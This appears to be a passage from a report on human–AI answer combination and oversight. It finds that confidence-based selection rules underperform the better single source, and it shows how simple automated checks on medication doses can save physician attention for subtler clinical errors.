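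In practice, nobody knows which answer is right. The researchers tried many ways of choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly based on confidence. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and pairing, even the best rule for each did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Sonnet's confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The potential benefit of human review is therefore much larger than what anyone has reliably achieved by combining answers this way.

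Simple programs can catch some errors that would otherwise be left to people or models. If the 50 subtle errors are all wrong doses, a program that compares each dose with the chart might stop 45 of them. The physician under load would then let through about 4 instead of 37. The program would not catch a reply that tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, so the physician's limited attention would be more useful for errors like that.
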